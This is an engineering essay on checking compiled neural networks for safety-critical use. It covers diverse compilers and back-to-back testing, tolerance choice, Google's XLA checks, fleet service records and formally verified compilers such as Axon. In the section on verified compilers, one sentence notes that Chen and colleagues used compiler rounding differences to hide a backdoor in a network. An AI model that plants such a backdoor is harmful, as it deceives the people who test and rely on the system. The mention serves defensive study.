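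A manufacturer that buys a certified runtime may still face these questions. The certificate normally applies to particular versions of the software, on particular hardware, under conditions listed in a safety manual. It can show that the supplier developed the runtime carefully enough for a given safety level, but not that the trained network recognises pedestrians or that the quantizer's calibration images included glare. If a separate compiler selects the kernels and builds the file that the runtime loads, the manufacturer also needs to check whether the certificate covers that compiler. If it doesn't, the compiler still needs a rating as a tool.

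Certification should make faults in the runtime rarer, but it does not make two channels that share the runtime independent. In the earlier model, a toolchain fault defeated both channels on one demand in 100,000 and caused 91% of their joint failures. If certification made that fault ten times rarer, it would still cause half of them. A team could reasonably prefer using one certified runtime in both channels to pairing it with a much less reliable one. That team should treat the runtime as a shared block, as a nuclear analyst would, and plan for its failure.

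### What accident-free service can show

Fly-by-wire airliners have flown for decades, but the safety targets are so strict that even a large fleet's service record can't confirm that its diverse computers meet them. According to Traverse and colleagues, a catastrophic failure must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By 2006 the Airbus fly-by-wire fleet had flown more than 40 million hours. Even if no such failure had occurred in that time, the record would give 99% confidence only that the rate was below about one in nine million hours, more than 100 times the target.

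A fault can also stay hidden through years of service. In June 2020, all three primary flight computers of a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes stopped working, so the crew braked manually and came to a stop about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had run on more than 8.7 million flights without a similar problem. The A330 also has dissimilar secondary computers, but they did not prevent the loss of these functions.

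Traverse and colleagues say that experience has fully justified having dissimilar primary and secondary computers. On one A320, both elevator and aileron computers failed when the air conditioning broke down, because some had a component that could not tolerate the heat. On one A340, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Diversity helped in both cases, but the failures were in hardware, so they don't show that a different compiler or code generator ever saved a flight.

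Even a perfect record for the 777 would not show how much its three compilers helped, because the aircraft also had thorough machine-code tests, strict development rules and a way to fly without the flight computers. An airliner with one compiler and the same other precautions might have done just as well. According to Ashmore and colleagues, DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, notes that developers usually can't measure how dissimilar two versions are, and so treats dissimilarity as an extra protection on top of its other requirements. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is Design Diversity Essential / Effective / Practical for Critical Systems?* (2024) lists shared software platforms among the challenges, and diverse tools and compilers only among the "potential" solutions.

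Maintenance records could provide better evidence than accident statistics. If a fault in one compiler affects the 777's flight computers, the lane built with that compiler should disagree with the other two lanes in all three computers at once. A random hardware failure would normally affect only one lane. Boeing or an airline could search old fault logs for this pattern and count how often the other lanes had outvoted the one with the compiler fault. If the search found no cases, the compilers may have been reliable enough after testing that their diversity never mattered.

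## Back-to-back comparison and toolchain diversity for neural networks

The Boeing 777 flies with code from three compilers running at once. A team that deploys neural networks can likewise run two toolchains in deployment, but it is cheaper to use the second only before release, by running the same model through both and investigating the differences. Testers of ordinary software have used this method, called back-to-back testing, for decades. In *Using Back-to-Back Testing for a Regression Test and Porting*, Vouk (1990) compared its efficiency and cost with those of testing a single version, for programs that developers had changed or moved to a new machine.

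### Running the comparison

Suppose a team has trained a pedestrian classifier in PyTorch and compiled it with TensorRT for the graphics card in a car. To check the compiled version, the team needs a reference that computes the same function by different means. The uncompiled PyTorch program is slow on a CPU, but it uses neither TensorRT's fusions nor the card's kernels. A second TensorRT build on the same card would be quick to make but of little use, because it would probably share most of the first build's faults.

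Large companies also have to trade independence against speed. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google checks its XLA compiler for TPUs. The software cuts a large graph into pieces, runs each fused piece on the chip, and compares the result with that of an unfused version on the same chip. To save time, it runs a much slower evaluator on a CPU only if the two results differ. But if a fault affects both versions alike, their results match, and the software skips the CPU check that could have exposed it.

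The test inputs should include ordinary photographs, near ties, extreme values, and the array and batch sizes that the car will use. Some tests have to run a sequence of events, such as loading new weights into a running system, because PyTorch's stale-weights bug appeared only then. To test a layer on its own, the team has to invent inputs, and random ones can again produce infinities and NaN. As Cano and colleagues explain, two infinities count as equal, so an overflow in both versions can hide a bug. Their software works backwards from each operation to find safe inputs.

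The team then compares the final scores and the output of each layer. Storing every intermediate number can take too much memory, so Google's system first reduces each array to its minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. These four values take up 16 bytes, compared with half a megabyte for an array of 131,072 single-precision numbers. Reordering an array doesn't change its summary, so engineers can't use that summary to detect a fault that puts the right numbers in the wrong places. The next layer's summary would probably change, though. Engineers save the full arrays only around the point where the summaries first diverge.

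When a difference is too large, the team should first check that both paths received the same pixels and that the intended provider actually ran. Finding the faulty layer is harder, because one wrong layer makes all the later ones look wrong too. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for checking training on many devices, avoids this problem by overwriting each module's inputs so that both versions receive the same numbers. An error in one module then can't spread to the next. Rounding differences also can't build up from layer to layer, so the tolerance for each module can be tighter.

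Inspecting the intermediate values in a compiled network can make a fault disappear. Cano and colleagues describe a program that rounded a number to 16 bits and subtracted the result from the original to find the rounding error. The compiler kept everything in 32-bit registers and skipped the rounding, so the program subtracted each number from itself and got zero for all 131,072 elements. When engineers split the kernel to inspect these values, the chip stored them in 16 bits, which restored the rounding and gave the correct answer. Google now stops the chip in the middle of the intact kernel and reads its registers. A team without such access should at least run its final comparison on the exact file it will ship, with no debugging outputs added.

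Engineers have to repeat the comparison after every change to a tool, driver, setting or calibration set, and after every rebuild that may select different kernels. Google runs some of its checks daily. One of them found a kernel that wrote to the same part of its output twice, overwriting a partial sum instead of adding to it. A few days later, before anyone had released a fix, a compiler update exposed a customer to the same fault, and the customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100. After that, the team took the checks' findings more seriously. When another customer's search system lost about 30% of its top results, a fix was already under way because a daily check had found the bug.

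### Choosing a tolerance

A common rule accepts a compiled value c if it is close enough to the reference value r:

|c − r| ≤ a + b|r|

The term b|r| allows larger numbers to differ by more, and a allows for small differences when r is close to zero. Suppose the team sets a to 0.0001 and b to 0.001, and two photographs give these scores:

| Photograph and path | Pedestrian | Signpost | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
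| Dusk, reference | 4.0012 | 4.0009 | Pedestrian |
| Dusk, compiled | 4.0008 | 4.0010 | Signpost |
| Noon, reference | 9.00 | 2.00 | Pedestrian |
| Noon, compiled | 8.40 | 2.50 | Pedestrian |

For the dusk photograph, the largest difference is 0.0004, within the tolerance of about 0.004, but the label changes. For the noon photograph, a difference of 0.6 is outside the tolerance, but the label stays the same. A team that compared only labels would investigate the dusk photograph and ignore the noon one, although the noon one is much stronger evidence of a fault.

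If no score moves by more than d, the margin between two scores can shrink by at most 2d. A label can therefore change only if the original margin was 2d or less. The dusk photograph had a margin of 0.0003, below the limit of 0.0008, so rounding can explain the change. The noon photograph had a margin of 7, so a difference of 0.6 could not have changed its label, but it could change the label of a photograph with a margin of 1.

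No compiler fix would stop the car from mistaking a pedestrian for a signpost at dusk, because the network could barely distinguish the two even before compilation. The team could make the car assume a possible pedestrian whenever the two score almost equally.

Engineers can base a and b on the differences between two paths they already trust. *TTrace* computes its thresholds, so the user doesn't have to guess them. For a quantized network, it helps to compare in two steps. Engineers can first simulate the 8-bit arithmetic in the training framework and judge whether the accuracy loss is acceptable, then compare the simulation with the compiled 8-bit network under a tight tolerance. Comparing the compiled network directly with the full-precision network would need a tolerance loose enough to hide many faults.

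A tolerance that is too tight also does harm, because it causes false alarms. In the experience of Cano and colleagues, compiler engineers start to ignore alerts if even 5% are false. Google reduces false alarms by making its CPU evaluator imitate the TPU's approximations of functions such as the exponential. This makes the evaluator a less independent reference, so the comparison can no longer detect when one of those approximations is too coarse for a particular network.

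### When two correct paths disagree

*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that when correct programs compare the results of finite-precision calculations, nothing can guarantee that they will reach the same decision. No choice of tolerance removes this problem for comparison in service.

Suppose a car runs the same pedestrian detector on two toolchains, and each channel reports a pedestrian if its confidence is at least 0.5. If one channel calculates 0.4999999 and the other 0.5000001, only the second reports a pedestrian, even though both results are correct to within rounding. Lowering the threshold to 0.499 doesn't prevent this, because two results can just as easily fall on opposite sides of 0.499.

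The disagreement can also grow. If the car brakes after three detections in a row, one channel may count its third detection while the other resets its count to zero. With only one channel braking, a voter might then flag a channel as failed, although neither has.

How often this happens depends on how much the paths differ. If confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two paths differ by one millionth, they will make different decisions for about one candidate in a million. With one candidate per frame and 30 frames per second, that is about once in nine hours of driving. Designers can compare the confidences before applying the threshold, where an ordinary tolerance works. They can then make the decision once, from an agreed value. Both paths then share the component that makes the decision, so it needs its own protection. This doesn't work for two different networks, because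 their confidences are rarely that close, but the car could wait a few frames to see whether a disagreement persists.

Deterministic inference removes another source of false alarms. Thinking Machines ran the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. When it used "batch-invariant" kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of how many other requests the server processes with it, all 1,000 outputs were identical. The company released the kernels' code, which works with PyTorch. If repeated runs on one path should match exactly, the tolerance between them can be zero, and any difference suggests a real fault, such as a race between threads or a read from uninitialized memory.

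This does not make two toolchains agree, because each still adds numbers in its own order. Full determinism also adds about 34% overhead, so a team may want to turn it on only for testing, but then it would be testing kernels that its customers never use. Anthropic's top-k bug appeared only for certain batch sizes, so a test that removed the effects of batch size could easily have missed it.

### Before release and in service

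Running one model on two paths before release tests the tools. Since the weights are the same, any difference beyond rounding must come from the software, the settings or the hardware. Running different models on different paths in service protects the system even from faults that nobody has found, including mistakes in the models themselves. The two methods detect different faults:

| Fault | One model on two paths, before release | Different models on different paths, in service |
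|---|---|---|
| Converter or compiler fault that affects many inputs | Catches it | Usually catches it |
| Compiler fault that needs a rare input | Misses it unless the tests include such an input | Catches it if the other path is free of it |
| Fault that depends on load or earlier events | Misses it unless the tests recreate them | Catches it if the channels' histories differ enough |
| Fault in a kernel library or driver under both paths | Misses it if it affects both results alike | Misses it if both models give the same wrong answer |
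| Mistake in the training data or the model's design | Misses it | Catches it if the other model is right |
| Wrong preparation of the image before it reaches both paths | Misses it | Misses it if both models react alike |

"Catches" means only that the outputs disagree, not that the system can tell which one is right.

Disagreements in service are also a poor way to find compiler bugs. If each of the two networks is wrong on one demand in 1,000, ordinary mistakes will make them disagree about 200 times in 100,000 demands. A compiler fault that corrupts one answer in 100,000 adds about one more disagreement. The team can find it by saving the input whenever the channels disagree and later running each model on its reference path. If a model's answer changes by more than rounding can explain, its toolchain is probably at fault.

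When a fault is in a shared lower layer, the reference path needs to differ in that layer. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) looked for bugs that arise between a compiler and its target platform, and found 2,034 test cases that exposed bugs in three compilers, including TVM. The bugs were memory overflows, integer overflows and compilations that silently did something unexpected. A CPU with plenty of memory would probably not overflow in the same place as a small accelerator, so it makes a better reference than another compiler on the same accelerator.

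### Trials with diverse versions

Experiments on ordinary embedded software give some idea of what a second compiler can detect. In diverse compiling, engineers build several versions of one program with different compilers or optimization settings and run them redundantly. Engineers already used this method against hardware faults and compiler defects. In *Evaluation of Diverse Compiling for Software-Fault Detection*, Höller, Kajtazovic and colleagues (2015) tested whether it could also reveal mistakes in the source code.

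Versions that share a programming mistake can still behave differently, because compilers arrange memory differently. If a programmer forgets to set a variable to zero, the program reads whatever the memory happens to contain, so two versions will often read different values and give different results. Höller and colleagues found that diverse compiling can help detect up to about 70% of memory-related bugs.

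An inference runtime can also contain uninitialized variables, so the technique could help there. However, chip makers often supply their kernels as finished machine code, which customers can't recompile. A wrong loop bound or a missing bias in the source would usually give the same wrong answer in every version. The 70% figure covers only one class of bugs in embedded programs, so it can't be used as a detection rate for neural networks.

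*Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compared two complete training toolchains, using a second, separately implemented stack to check the fine-tuning of a language model for clinical use. Some of the faults it found were outside the framework, for instance in how the software formats text before splitting it into tokens. It also reports that versions that changed something the two original stacks had in common revealed faults that comparing those two stacks could not. This supports choosing a second toolchain by which layers it doesn't share with the first, rather than by how many of its tools have different names.

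Running a second copy of a model in service roughly doubles the computation, so researchers have also tried to check a single path as it runs. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) compares two such checks on language models. It flips 1, 2, 64 or 256 bits during inference, in 8,000 runs for each combination of model, dataset and method. One check relies on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the product of a row of weights w and an input x:

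|w · x| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w, which the software can calculate in advance. If the two lengths are 2 and 3, the product must lie between −6 and 6. In the 16-bit format used for these tests, flipping one bit can turn 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10³⁸, which the check would catch. But a faulty kernel that reads the wrong column and returns 0.9 instead of 1.5 stays within the limit. Such checks help catch random hardware errors but can't replace a comparison with another implementation.

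### One toolchain or several

Google's testing of XLA is the best argument for concentrating on a single toolchain. XLA has more than 40,000 test definitions, which expand to nearly 200,000 cases and well over a million test runs across different back ends. Additional checks by Cano and colleagues have led to fixes for 142 bugs, most of them silent, and 103 more fixes are under review. Google can also test the compiler on its own production models. A less popular compiler may lack the engineers and the variety of models needed for such thorough testing.

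The same numbers support the opposite argument, since one of the most extensive test suites in the field had missed all those bugs. Some appeared only with settings that were not yet the default. Cano and colleagues say that engineers were sceptical about such bugs until some turned up in production, and they conclude that a compiler's correctness is never settled.

Suppose a team is choosing between one very good toolchain shared by both channels and two much worse ones. The two channels' networks each make a mistake of their own on one demand in 1,000, independently. With the shared toolchain, a toolchain fault defeats both channels on one demand in a million. With two toolchains, each spoils one answer in 10,000.

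| Toolchains | Joint failures per million demands | Demands per million on which only one channel fails |
|---|---|---|
| One very good toolchain | 2.0 | About 2,000 |
| Two worse toolchains with unrelated faults | 1.2 | About 2,200 |
| Two worse toolchains, with 1% of faults in common | 2.2 | About 2,200 |

The worse toolchains fail 100 times as often and still give fewer joint failures, provided their faults are unrelated. The advantage disappears if 1% of the faults come from a shared library or driver and make both channels fail together. Independence between the toolchains therefore matters more than the quality of the second one, but many toolchains share lower layers. The worse toolchains also produce about 200 extra disagreements per million demands, each of which may make a car brake unnecessarily.

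The choice hardly matters if dark or blurred pictures already make the networks fail together far more often than this. Most teams would benefit from using a second toolchain for pre-release comparison before considering one for service. The comparison would catch bad conversions that change several per cent of labels. A fault in the reference path can waste a few hours of an engineer's time, but it can't cause an accident by itself.

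AI could make a second toolchain much cheaper to build. But in the experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, voting helped least when a single language model had written all the programs. A team that has one AI system write both toolchains may get the same mistakes in both.

### Simpler and verified compilers

Instead of adding a second compiler, a team can try to make the first one more trustworthy, most easily by using a compiler that does less. A simple code generator could turn each layer of a small classifier into plain nested loops, without fusing layers or timing alternative kernels, and an inspector could read the result. In Google's data, 25% of the bugs were in the part of the compiler that simplifies and rewrites the graph, and 43% were in the lowest-level code, which handles such things as vector registers and tiled loops. A simple generator would leave out the rewrites and much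 of the low-level code. Without fusion it would also be slow, which may be acceptable for a small network or a reference path, but hardly for a large language model.

Translation validation keeps the optimizations but checks the result of each one. A recent example is the Axon compiler. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote all of the compiler and its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) explains that, after each optimization, a checker examines whether the new program still means the same as the old one. If the checker can't confirm this, Axon discards the change and goes on to the next optimization, so a bug in an optimization makes the program slower instead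 of wrong.

A fully verified compiler comes with a proof that it translates every program correctly. Writing such a proof used to take a lot of work. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler for C, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Even a complete proof depends on a description of the machine. If Axon's description of an instruction is wrong, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the real machine. Axon's developer therefore had the coding agent write a version of the description that can be run and tested.

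Many useful neural network optimizations, such as folding batch normalization into a convolution, change the rounding, a difficulty that CompCert and Axon mostly avoid. A checker that requires bit-identical results would reject these optimizations, while one that assumes exact arithmetic would accept them but miss the rounding differences that Chen and colleagues used to hide a backdoor. Researchers have verified individual graph rewrites with automated solvers, as Cano and colleagues note, but these proofs don't cover the low-level code where Google found most of its bugs.

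One can also prove properties of the machine code directly, which removes the need to assume that the compiler is free of bugs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes such a proof for a complete program for ordinary PC processors. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest effort of this kind, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This type of work used to take experts years.

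Claude took existing test programs for 239 entry points and proved that each would finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 MB. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction, which few companies could have paid people to write.

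So proofs now take far less labour, but these particular proofs would do little for a compiled classifier. A program that answered "no pedestrian" to every photograph would satisfy them because it would never crash. The team would need to prove that the compiled network matches its source model within a tolerance. Proofs of what a program computes are possible too. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows its published specification, and built a verified interpreter for part of Python. Anthropic still compared that interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

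Hardware is a larger obstacle. Anthropic's model covers single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor, and OpenNET lists threading and abnormal hardware behaviour among the remaining risks. A graphics card runs thousands of threads, and a proof about its kernels would have to rule out faults such as missing synchronization. NVIDIA's compiler tools and many of its kernels are also proprietary, so outsiders would have to work from the machine code and an incomplete description of the chip.

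Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is specifying and modelling the right thing. They work for a company that sells verification expertise, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the technology and warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. For a neural network, someone would still have to choose the numerical tolerance. A verified runtime for a small 8-bit classifier on a single-threaded processor now looks practical, because integer sums avoid most of the rounding problem. For networks on graphics cards, comparison with a separate implementation is likely to remain less work than verification for some time.
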